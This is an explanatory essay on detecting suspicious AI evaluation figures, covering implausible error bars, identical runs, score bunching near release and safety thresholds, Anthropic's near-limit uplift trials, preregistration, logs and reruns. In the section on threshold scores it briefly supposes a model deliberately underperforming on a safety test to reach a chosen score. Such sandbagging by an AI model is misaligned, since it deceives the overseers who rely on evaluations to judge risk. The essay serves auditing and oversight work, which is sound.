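At a score of 80 percent, a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires 160,000 questions. If a report gives that error for a benchmark of 500 questions, the figure either reflects only the spread between runs or is a mistake. A similar calculation exposed a fault in one of the most influential papers on training language models.

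In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They then applied this finding to train Chinchilla, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model).

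They estimated the best division in three ways. The third fitted a formula for the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with N parameters and D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They calculated a = β/(α + β) from the fitted exponents. The best model size grows as compute raised to the power a, so a = 0.5 if model size and data grow at the same rate. Their interval for a was 0.454 to 0.455.

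Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, thought this implausibly narrow. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a figure in the original paper, reading each model's size and computing power from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave 245 models, and they left out five outliers. They measured the uncertainty of their own fit by bootstrapping. They drew 240 points at random from the remaining 240, allowing repeats, and refitted the formula, doing this 4,000 times. The spread of the fitted values shows how far the estimate might have moved with other data.

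Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80 percent interval about 0.046 wide. The interval Hoffmann and colleagues published was 0.001 wide. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, matching it would take 46² times as many training runs as the 240 Besiroglu and colleagues used, or about 510,000. They round 46 up to 50 and get 600,000, though their printed calculation, 240 × 2,116 = 600,000, pairs the unrounded multiplier with the rounded result. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500 runs.

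A simpler clue was the published interval for the exponent on the amount of training text, which was 0.542 to 0.543. That exponent is 1 − a by definition, so its interval should have been 0.545 to 0.546, and rounding cannot explain the difference.

After the first version of the re-examination appeared in April 2024, Borgeaud, a lead author of the original paper, publicly explained the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. It also stopped early during bootstrapping, so each new fit barely moved from its starting point. The results were therefore almost identical, which made the interval narrow.

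Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the paper gave too few digits for β. It reported 0.28, but a comment in the source file had 0.2849. For a typical 100 billion tokens, that rounding changes the data term of the formula by about 13 percent, and it caused most of the visible mismatch between the formula and the data.

The correction did not change the paper's main conclusion. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods. The corrected fit gives around 20, which agrees with both of them and with Chinchilla itself. But later studies had used the faulty values, and Besiroglu and colleagues list several, including some by their own organisation, Epoch AI.

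Reading data from a picture adds errors, and the loss could be read from the colours only to within about 0.01. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, repeated the check with 115 points from a figure that shows the loss on an axis. They got an interval about 0.045 wide, so misread colours did not cause the disagreement. The points come from the original experiments, so this confirms the calculation but not the scaling law.

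Sun and Xiao could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting each bootstrap fit from the finished fit, a common shortcut, but Borgeaud's account remains the confirmed cause. In either case, an ordinary programming mistake produced an interval that would need half a million experiments to justify.

### Standard deviations that are too alike

Error figures can also agree too well with one another. In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) noticed this in a psychology paper by Sanna and colleagues. In one experiment, participants walked up to a theatre stage, walked down to the orchestra pit or stayed where they were, then poured hot sauce for a stranger to eat. The three groups of 15 poured averages of 39.74, 85.74 and 65.73 grams, but their standard deviations were 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

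Simonsohn tested whether chance could produce such similar values:

1. He calculated the standard deviation of the three standard deviations, which is 0.54.
2. He simulated the experiment 100,000 times, drawing 15 random values for each group from bell curves with the reported averages and a common standard deviation of 25.11.
3. He counted how often the simulated standard deviations were at least as alike as the real ones. This happened 1.3 percent of the time.
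4. He did the same for two other experiments in the paper and combined the three. Only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had standard deviations as similar as the published ones.

Giving all the groups the same true spread favours the researchers, because real groups would differ more. Simonsohn then looked for innocent explanations. Other teams' results from similar experiments varied far more, and the raw data ruled out a copying error. He used a related test on a paper by another psychologist, Dirk Smeesters, in which group averages were too similar. Smeesters suggested that he might have miscoded two questions, but Simonsohn replied that miscoding would add noise rather than remove it. Universities investigated both cases, and both researchers resigned. The draft of *Just Post It* refers to fabricated data, while the published abstract uses the more careful "suspected fraud".

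Simonsohn (2014), in *Fake Data*, compares these cases with Mendel's pea counts, which were about as improbable. Selection could explain Mendel's counts because they matched his theory. The psychologists had predicted that some averages would differ, but their theories did not require equal standard deviations, so selecting results to fit the theories would not have made the standard deviations equal. By this reasoning, selection is a more plausible explanation for Lazzarini's smooth totals than for the hot-sauce data, because his totals agree with a prediction. He would still have needed about 1,800 series to find one that smooth.

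The same test works on AI reports that give a standard deviation over repeated runs. The standard error of a standard deviation is roughly SD/√(2n), or about a third of its value for five runs. The standard deviations for eight benchmarks with five runs each should therefore differ noticeably even if the true spreads are equal, and it would be very strange for all eight to fall between 0.60 and 0.62.

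However, the developer may have calculated the error bars from the binomial formula instead of measuring them. On 500 items, scores of 78 and 82 percent give standard errors of 1.85 and 1.72 points, so similar scores on benchmarks of the same size will have similar error bars. The developer may also have pooled the runs and reported one value for all the benchmarks.

### When identical runs are innocent

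In the most extreme case, every run gets the same score. For the model with 40 uncertain items out of 500, five independent runs would all match by chance about once in 9,000 sets of five, but several ordinary settings make them match every time.

One is a fixed random seed, which makes a model that picks words at random produce the same words again, provided the calculations are also the same. *CoRun* (2026) tested this on three models with a moderately random setting. Each model gave the same answer to each of 32 prompts whether it received them one at a time or all together, although the answers were at most eight tokens long. Test software can also store a model's answers and reuse them when a prompt is repeated, without running the model again.

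Deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, should have the same effect but often doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. The tiny difference that results can change which token is most probable, and therefore the rest of the answer.

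The effect on scores can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs with this setting. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites shifts of up to 16.6 points from changing only the software that runs the model. Some of this software has a mode that prevents such differences, but the user has to turn it on. Identical scores on long answers are therefore easy to explain if the developer used that mode or stored the answers, but harder if the model ran on an ordinary shared server.

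An auditor can usually tell whether the settings explain the match by comparing the answers from the five runs. If the answers are identical word for word, the software repeated the same output, and the five runs provide no more information than one. If the wording differs throughout but the score is always exactly 400, the settings do not explain the match.

Getting the same answers in every run also doesn't make the score more accurate. Miller warns against turning down a model's randomness just to get steadier results, because doing so can change what the test measures. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies by question, spread evenly from one third to one. Its average score is 66.7 percent. If it must always give its more probable answer, it gets right every question where its chance was above one half, and its score becomes 75 percent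 in every run.

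## Scores that land on a threshold

A margin of error matters most when a decision depends on the score. If a company has promised to release a model once it scores 80 percent on a 500-item test, two answers can decide whether it releases the model, because they are the difference between 79.8 and 80.2 percent.

When an evaluation has a pass threshold, a score only needs to be on the right side of it. If the threshold is 80 percent, a developer whose model scores 79.8 percent has a strong reason to look for one more correct answer, while a developer at 84 percent has none. Lazzarini, by contrast, was estimating π, so a closer estimate was always better, whether it was slightly too high or slightly too low.

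A developer benefits when a score lands just above a product target or just below a safety limit. Crossing a safety limit may oblige the developer to add costly protections or delay the release. A weaker test setup can lower a safety score, and the model itself may deliberately underperform to reach a chosen score.

A single score near a threshold is weak evidence of anything. If a model's true ability is exactly 80 percent, nearly half of honest runs on 500 items will score within a point of that. Researchers therefore look for bunching, a surplus of results on the favoured side of a threshold across many reports.

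### The caliper test

Social scientists have a well-known threshold of their own. They usually call a result statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and journals have tended to prefer significant results. The distance from zero in standard errors is the z-score. Replication Index's *Caliper Test* describes how to look for bunching around 1.96:

1. Convert every published result to a z-score.
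2. Choose a narrow band, the caliper, centred on the threshold. A 10 percent caliper runs from 1.764 to 2.156.
3. Count the results in the upper and lower halves of the band.
4. Use the binomial distribution to find the chance of so many results in the upper half if each half were equally likely.

The test relies on the band around the threshold being narrow. Honestly reported z-scores can follow almost any smooth curve, but a short enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly flat, so about half the results in the band should fall on each side of the threshold.

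Gerber and Malhotra (2008), in *Do statistical reporting standards affect what is published?*, applied the test to two leading political science journals. They rejected the hypothesis of no publication bias at the level of 1 in 32 billion. According to Replication Index, they also found strong evidence of bias in two leading sociology journals.

The test cannot identify who caused the surplus. BITSS, a research-transparency initiative at Berkeley, has a course page about the study that mentions authors who leave weak results unpublished, enlarge a sample after a result just misses the threshold, or try one analysis after another. Gerber and Malhotra deliberately defined publication bias broadly enough to cover any cause.

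### Twenty-nine reports out of forty

Suppose a reader collects 40 reports of scores within a point of a release target, and 29 of them are on the passing side. If each report had an even chance of falling on either side, independently of the others, the chance of 29 or more would be

[C(40,29) + C(40,30) + … + C(40,40)]/2⁴⁰ = 0.32 percent

or about one in 311. C(40,29) is the number of ways to choose which 29 of the 40 reports pass.

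An even split could become 29 against 11 in two ways. Nine developers may have pushed a failing score over the threshold, which turns 20 and 20 into 29 and 11 and makes those nine published scores wrong. Or nobody changed a score and the published numbers are right, but another 18 failing reports never appeared because the developers kept training those models or shelved them.

The small probability also depends on the assumption that an honest score in the band is as likely to pass as to fail. If honest scores become more common towards the passing side, so that 60 percent of those in the band should pass, 29 or more of the 40 will pass 7 percent of the time. If the 40 scores were four from each of ten models, and each model's scores always rose or fell together, the evidence would be closer to seven or more heads in ten tosses, which happens 17 percent of the time. The reader should also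 choose the width of the band before counting, since trying several widths and reporting the most striking result is best-of-k selection.

Only some ways of tuning leave a jump at the threshold. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) considers a researcher who reports the first result if it passes, and otherwise tries again and reports the better of the two. This strategy always leaves a jump, because honest results with normal random errors follow a smooth curve.

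For models whose true ability equals the threshold, one retry after a failure makes scores just above the threshold 1.5 times as common as scores just below it. About 60 percent of the scores in a narrow band around the threshold will pass. Even if every developer retried this way, a caliper test on 40 reports would find a significant surplus of passing scores only about one time in three. A developer who always runs the benchmark twice and reports the better score leaves no jump at the threshold, because the inflated scores still follow a smooth curve.

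### The density test

The density test comes from economics, where researchers often compare people just above a cutoff with people just below it, such as students who barely passed an exam with students who barely failed. The comparison is fair only if the students could not choose their side. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed a way to check this:

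1. Sort the scores into narrow bins, with no bin crossing the cutoff.
2. On each side separately, fit a line to the heights of the bins near the cutoff, giving the closest bins the most weight.
3. Extend each line to the cutoff and read its height there, f₋ from below and f₊ from above.
4. Calculate the jump, θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋, and divide it by its standard error.

For n scores and lines that use data up to a distance h from the cutoff, the standard error is approximately

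√[(4.8/(nh)) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)]

Suppose there are 1,000 reports, h is 5 points, and at the cutoff the line fitted from above is at 6 percent of reports per point and the line from below is at 4 percent. The jump is ln 1.5, or 0.41, with a standard error of 0.20, so it is barely significant. A caliper test that counts reports within one point of the cutoff would find about 60 above and 40 below. If each report were equally likely to land on either side, at least 60 of 100 would land above 2.8 percent of the time. The two tests are about equally sensitive here, but the density test allows for a slope, which can skew the caliper test's result.

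McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives, where neither candidate can control the exact count. He expected no jump at the winning threshold and found none. He did find a jump in the House's votes on bills, where party leaders can count their supporters beforehand and pressure the last few members they need.

Someone may have manipulated the scores even if a test finds no jump. In *RDD Equivalence*, Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests on data from 36 published studies to see whether the data could rule out an upward jump of 50 percent. More than 44 percent of the tests could not rule it out. This doesn't support Fitzgerald's conclusion that meaningful manipulation is still widespread, because a dataset may be too small to rule out a jump even when there was none.

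### Bunching in medical prediction models

Nobody appears to have published a bunching study of AI benchmark scores or safety evaluations. The closest study covers models that predict illness, many of them built with machine learning. Researchers usually report these models' AUC, the ranking measure from the premature-birth studies. They often call a model good or excellent once its AUC passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, although these labels have no scientific basis.

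In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) used a program to extract 306,888 AUC values from more than 19 million medical abstracts. They left out confidence limits, sorted the remaining values into bins 0.01 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts. Compared with the curve, there were clear surpluses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and shortfalls just below, amounting to thousands of values.

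Rounding could have produced the same spike at the threshold, since an author might report both 0.78 and 0.83 as 0.8. White and colleagues therefore excluded the 2,106 values with a single decimal. Their bins also grouped values of exactly 0.80 with those just below it, so the surplus is in values above 0.80.

The shortage of low values persisted in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, so rejection by editors is a less likely explanation. Researchers may still have not submitted their poor models. White and colleagues suggest other causes, including trying many models, choosing a lucky random seed and collecting data until the AUC was high enough. Some researchers do these things without realising that they inflate the result.

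White and colleagues were surprised to find a shortfall just below 0.55 and a surplus just below 0.57, where no label changes. They suggest that authors avoid values that would round to 0.5, the score for guessing. This is possible, but they thought of it after seeing the data, so this part of the pattern is weaker evidence than the surpluses they had predicted.

### Why AI reports are hard to test

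A bunching study needs many reports that face the same kind of threshold, and few exist for the most important safety tests. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* compared seven leading developers and listed only one controlled trial, run by Anthropic, of how much a model helps people plan a biological attack.

The caliper test can establish little when only a few results fall near the threshold. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) applied it to estimates of learning lost to school closures, but at the standard width only three estimates fell inside the band, one of them on the significant side. Even if all three had fallen on that side, the result would occur by chance one time in eight.

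Coarse scores can also raise the share of passes near a threshold. A 500-item benchmark has eleven possible scores between 79 and 81 percent, from 395 to 405 correct answers. If 80 percent counts as a pass, six of the eleven pass, which alone raises the chance of 29 or more passes in 40 reports from 0.3 to 1.6 percent. A 30-item benchmark has only one possible score in that band, exactly 80 percent, so every report in the band would pass.

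Selective publication can look almost identical to tuning. If developers release only models that pass, and publish reports only for released models, there will be no failing reports. The distribution of scores gives a clue, because withholding failures only removes scores below the threshold, while pushing scores over it also creates a surplus just above. But teams that stop training once their model reaches an 80 percent threshold also create that surplus, and their models may really be that good.

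A team can also set a safety limit after a pilot test and place it just beyond the pilot result. The next score will then probably land close to the limit, on the passing side. This would show up as bunching in a caliper test even though nobody altered a score. Readers of a safety report therefore need to know when the limit was set as well as when the result was obtained.

### Biology trials close to their limits

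The best public examples of near-threshold results come from the system cards, or test reports, that Anthropic publishes with its Claude models. Some of these cards describe an uplift trial, in which one group of people works on a dangerous task with a model's help and a control group has only the internet. The uplift is the first group's average score divided by the control group's.

To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and considered 5 or more a significant additional risk. The control group scored an average of 25 ± 13 percent and the group with Claude scored 63 ± 13 percent, an uplift of 2.53.

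Anthropic's account of the trial does not define the ± figures. The table shows a rough 95 percent range for the uplift under three readings of those figures, assuming nine people in each group.

| Possible meaning of ± 13 | Range for the uplift |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation between participants | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 95 percent margin of error for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 |

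All three ranges include 2.8, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below the lower limit. Anthropic also called the result too close to rule out the danger, and released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy allows it to apply a higher standard before it is sure a model needs one, and that it may relax the protections if the model later proves less capable. A developer who wanted to stay under the limit would have used the 2.53 to argue for weaker protections.

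No model could have reached the upper limit in this trial. The control average was 25 percent, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic gave an alternative limit, a gain of 80 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 75. Staying below these limits was therefore no reassurance. The card attributes them to a threat analysis but does not give the date of that analysis.

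In November 2025, Anthropic reported a harder trial for Claude Opus 4.5, in which experts with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. The company says it registered two warning levels beforehand: an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. A critical failure is a mistake likely to make the whole protocol useless. The group with Claude averaged 5.8 critical failures and had an uplift of 1.97.

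The group with Claude scored 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reported uplift of 1.97 implies a control score of about 0.339. If the control group had scored half a percentage point lower, the uplift would have been 2. Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 1.97. If each group had ten people and their scores had a spread of 13 points, as one reading of the earlier trial suggests, the range would be about 1.5 to 2.6.

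Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 did not cross its next biological threshold, which concerns raising a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one, and released the model under ASL-3. It admitted that this judgement was "less clear" than it would like. The company had good reasons not to treat the uplift of 1.97 as decisive, since the participants still made critical errors and a written protocol is a poor substitute for laboratory work. The same reasons would have applied equally to an uplift of 2.03, so it is unclear what purpose the registered level served.

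Three months later, in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic said it had lowered the limit for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8 after further analysis and consultation with experts. Fewer failures mean a more capable helper, so the lower limit made the warning harder to trigger. The account no longer mentions the limit on uplift. It also gives Opus 4.5 a score of 0.61 and 5.6 failures, instead of 0.668 and 5.8, without explaining the difference.

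The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which averaged 6.6 failures, but it mattered for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the summary *RSP Evaluations*, participants with that model averaged 4.3 failures, which would have triggered the old warning but not the new one. Anthropic had published the new limit before that result, after models had come near the old limit but before any had crossed it. The new limit may well be a better measure of danger, but a reader can't judge that without the analysis behind it.

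Later decisions depend less on numbers. Anthropic called its June 2026 ruling on Claude Mythos 5 a "much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and in September it ruled "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare expert talent in developing novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the September ruling but notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the evaluations behind it. Thresholds stated in words avoid false precision, but auditors cannot run a bunching test on them.

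### Research tasks on both sides of a limit

Anthropic also tests whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A score below a set threshold rules this out, and a score above it means the model needs closer scrutiny.

| Test | Limit | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks, weighted average | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.6124 |
| Hard software repairs, out of 45 | 22.5 | 21 | 21.24 |

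The research scores are slightly over the limit and the software scores slightly under it. Together with the uplifts of 2.53 and 1.97, they make six results near a limit, four of them on the reassuring side. Six fair coin tosses would give at least four heads 34 percent of the time, and the results of successive models on the same tasks are not independent. For many of its danger tests, Anthropic also reports whichever version of the model scored highest. This best-of-k selection pushes the figure towards the limit, which works against Anthropic.

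The rule for the software test specifies an average over ten runs, which can't produce 21.24. An average over 25 runs can, if the model solved 531 tasks in total, and 25 is the number of runs Anthropic gives for the full benchmark. If the model's chances of success across tasks follow the U-shaped distribution that Wang found to be common, the standard error of a 25-run average is about 0.5 tasks for these 45 tasks and about 2.4 for new tasks of the same kind. So the model is probably below the limit on this set, but it could easily have scored above the limit on another.

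Anthropic concluded that neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 had crossed the research threshold, relying partly or mainly on surveys of its own staff. For the Opus 4.5 survey, Anthropic had set a numerical limit, and none of the 18 participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher. For the Opus 4.6 survey, it set no limit in advance. Eleven of the 16 participants said this replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

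Anthropic then contacted the five who had given worrying answers. All five had an easier or different threshold in mind, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and the final count was none out of 16. Anthropic had a reason to ask, because several of the five had given other answers that seemed to contradict their forecast. But it mentions no similar follow-up with the other eleven, some of whom may also have misread the question. This is the same one-sided checking as rereading only the items a model got wrong. Anthropic disclosed the original answers and published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

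## What can clear a suspicious figure

A developer whose score exactly matches its forecast, or falls just inside a safety limit, may have done nothing wrong, but readers can't confirm that from the published number. Other evidence can help, such as a dated forecast, a complete log, a second run by someone else, or a procedure that hid the score from the people who could have influenced it.

### A forecast recorded before training ended

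Advance registration means recording a dated prediction or analysis plan before anyone knows the result. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early case for a large language model. Shortly after training began, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Before training ended, it also registered a forecast of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of that computing power.

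The HumanEval forecast was not a forecast of the benchmark score. OpenAI fitted the curve

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where C is computing power, α and k are constants, and E averages over problems. Averaging logarithms gives the geometric mean of the pass rates, which is more sensitive to hard problems than the ordinary average. If a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, the ordinary average is 50 percent and the geometric mean is 30. Readers therefore can't compare the forecast with the 67.0 percent that OpenAI reported as GPT-4's HumanEval score.

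OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate. It divided the other 149 into six groups by difficulty and plotted the result for only one, the third easiest. There, GPT-4's result falls very close to the forecast curve. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. It gives no numbers for any of the six groups, so readers can't calculate how many standard errors separated the forecast from the result.

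If the groups were of equal size, the plot covers about 25 of the 164 problems, and OpenAI could have chosen it because it fitted best. But OpenAI sorted the problems by the smaller models' results, so GPT-4's own answers did not influence the grouping. It also reported the group that missed the forecast. The account is probably honest, but it doesn't link to a dated copy of the forecast, so outsiders have to trust that it was registered in advance.

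Later work makes the accuracy of OpenAI's forecast look impressive. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested similar forecasts by fitting a curve to models trained with less computing power and predicting the score of the one trained with the most. The forecasts were useful only when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the target's computing power, and OpenAI had worked from a thousandth. The study used different models and a different benchmark, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was lucky. Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the wrong options. A model can assign more probability to the right answer than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability has grown faster.

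A registered forecast proves that nobody adjusted the forecast to fit the result. But a forecast of 80 percent also gives the team a target, and the team can keep correcting the test setup until the score reaches it. To rule that out, the team has to register the setup too.

### Registering for the next model

Registration protects a medical trial because the patients' results do not exist when the researchers commit to a plan. But anyone can query a released language model at any time, so a researcher can try fifty prompts, register the best one and then run the study.

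Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this. The researcher uses current models to settle the whole procedure, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and then runs the real analysis on the first eligible model released. The registration must specify the prompts, the sampling settings, the rules for reading and rejecting answers, and the statistical tests. It must also define eligibility precisely enough that a stranger could decide whether a new release qualifies.

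They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. No one had tried to change the diary keepers' diets, and the second day was lower about half the time. A setup counted as "hacked" if it labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time.

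Thomas and colleagues tested 20 models with 11 setups and found 23 hacked combinations in the review task and 44 in the diary task. On the next model, the same setup failed to give the false result in 17 of the 23 cases (73.9 percent) and 32 of the 44 (72.7 percent). They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven setups that had hacked its predecessor failed on it.

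That earlier model, GPT 5.4, was not on the registered list of pilot models because it had come out shortly before the registration. Replacing it with the last listed model, GPT 5.3 Chat, gives five hacked setups, and all five fail on Grok 4.20, so the late addition didn't make the result look better.

The diary test is weaker than it looks. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach 53 percent about three times in ten, so many of these hacks may be chance results, which have no reason to repeat. The published results support this. In the diary task, 44 of 184 usable combinations (24 percent) reached the threshold. Of the setups that reached it on one model, 27 percent did so again on the next, hardly above the overall rate. Only two of the 44 reached 59 percent, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. The experiment shows that registration stops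 a researcher from benefiting from luck, but it provides little evidence about a prompt that pushes every model hard in one direction.

The review task gives more reason for caution because some hacks did carry over from one model to the next. About 12 percent of all usable combinations reached the threshold, but the rate was 26 percent among those whose setup had just reached it on the previous model. Several of these setups gave the model ten reviews at once, which may affect different models in a similar way.

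Thomas and colleagues considered several ways to beat the protocol. A researcher who registers the setup with the strongest false effect, or the one that has worked most often, still fails at least 60 percent of the time. One who lists only one company's models fails at least half the time, though these samples are small. A researcher could also register many plans in secret and publish the one that works. Registries partly prevent this. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a delay. Waiting for a newer model without registering is not enough, since four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one setup.

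Repeating a test with the next eligible model has little downside. The median wait for a new one would have been about ten days, and when Thomas and colleagues planted real effects in the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

Registering a test setup before a model's release date works for outsiders, but a developer has the model in-house long before then and can query unfinished versions during training. A developer would have to register its setup before the training run, and readers would still have to trust that nobody tuned the setup on the unfinished versions. An outside tester who registers a setup before the release and runs it on release day gives better evidence.

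### Records for every item

A score of 80 percent on 500 items summarises 500 verdicts, and most checks on the score are easier when the auditor has the individual verdicts. A useful log has at least the following entries.

| Log entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Item number and benchmark version | Find missing items and confirm how many the tester scored |
| Run number, start time and reason for ending | Count the runs and look for gaps |
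| Model version, prompt and settings | Repeat the run |
| Full text of every attempt, including errors | Grade the answers again and see which failures the tester retried |
| Extracted answer, verdict and grader version | Recalculate the score and trace the effect of each correction |

Missing items can matter more than the standard error. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 382 of 477 scores 80.1 percent. On all 500, its score could be anywhere from 76.4 to 81.0 percent, depending on the missing 23. A log shows which problems are missing, so anyone can check whether other models often fail them.

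A log would also show how OpenAI arrived at two odd HumanEval scores in the GPT-4 report, 67.0 percent for GPT-4 and 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5. HumanEval has 164 problems, and the closest possible results are 110 correct answers (67.07 percent) and 79 (48.17 percent). These round to 67.1 and 48.2, so a single run with ordinary rounding could not produce either printed score. Both scores fit if OpenAI cut off the extra decimals, as Lazzarini did. Truncation is a good guess, because only about one in six scores with one decimal would fit it by chance, but averages over several runs could also produce both numbers.

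Discarded runs are harder to find, because the person who deletes a run can also delete its log. To make deletions detectable, the software can number every run and store in each record a hash of the previous one, a short code calculated from that record's contents. If someone later removes or edits a record, the hashes after it no longer match. The team has to publish the latest hash regularly, because otherwise it could rebuild the whole chain.

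Billing records are a cruder check. If each item uses about 6,000 tokens, a run of 500 items uses three million. Suppose the log contains three runs but the account shows 27 million tokens for the same week. Then 18 million tokens are unexplained, enough for six more runs. The team may have used them for debugging or another benchmark, so the auditor should ask before counting them as hidden runs. A developer that runs the model on its own machines may have no bill.

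Even a complete log covers only what happened during testing. If the model saw the questions in training, the log will accurately record correct answers from a contaminated model. Logs also contain the questions, and publishing those can spoil a private benchmark. To avoid this, a developer can publish only the item numbers and whether each answer was marked correct, and show the full text to an auditor in confidence. The published data is enough to recalculate the score and its standard error.

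### Running the test again

Once a model is public, outsiders can rerun an evaluation without the developer's cooperation. Epoch AI reports that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs. The match is reassuring because outsiders using different software had no obvious reason to reproduce an inflated score.

The agreement is loose, though. Epoch tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same. A rerun that gives 77 percent is therefore consistent with a published score of 75, 77 or 80.

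Suppose a model's true ability is 77 percent, and its developer ran it ten times on these questions and published the best run. If the answers vary as much as Wang found typical, one run differs from the model's average on these questions by about 2.1 points, so the published score would be about 3.3 points too high. A single outside run would differ significantly from the published score only about one time in seven. Averaging 16 outside runs would raise that only to about one time in four, because the published score still comes from one run, which can easily be 3 points high by luck. Reruns can establish the right score quite precisely without showing why the published one was different.

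The error can also be the outside evaluator's. When Epoch ran open models through the companies that host them, some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others allowed shorter answers than they advertised. One host did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels, and a reader might have suspected that the matching scores were invented.

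To catch such faults, testers adjust their setup until it reproduces known scores. This is sensible, but it weakens the rerun as evidence, because a tester who stops looking for errors once the developer's number appears is correcting only toward that number. Testers can avoid this by adjusting the setup on an older model, then keeping it fixed when they test the new one.

The best-known mismatch was on Epoch's own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25 percent, when no earlier model had passed 2 percent. After o3's public release in April 2025, Epoch measured its score at about 10 percent. Epoch said the two tests used sets of 180 and 290 problems. For sets of those sizes, a 15-point gap is about four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation.

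Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, more computing power for each answer, or an older set of problems. OpenAI staff said that the released o3 was tuned for speed and everyday use, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version, confirmed that the released one was a different model. OpenAI's announcement had also included a lower score, obtained with less computing power, that was close to Epoch's. Together these facts explain the gap without any false count, but they also mean that the headline score was for a system the public could not buy.

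OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems, so some readers suspected that it had trained on them. The rerun doesn't test this, because it compared two versions with different resources, and either could have been trained on the problems. A fairer test would give one model both the problems OpenAI had seen and comparable ones OpenAI hadn't.

### Hiding the score until the setup is frozen

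Physicists have used blind analysis for decades to prevent one-sided correction. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) recommended it to other sciences in *Blind analysis*, an article in *Nature*. A computer program alters the data while the researchers debug their methods, for example by adding a hidden constant or random noise, or by swapping group labels. The researchers restore the original data only after they agree that the analysis is finished, and they accept whatever result they find.

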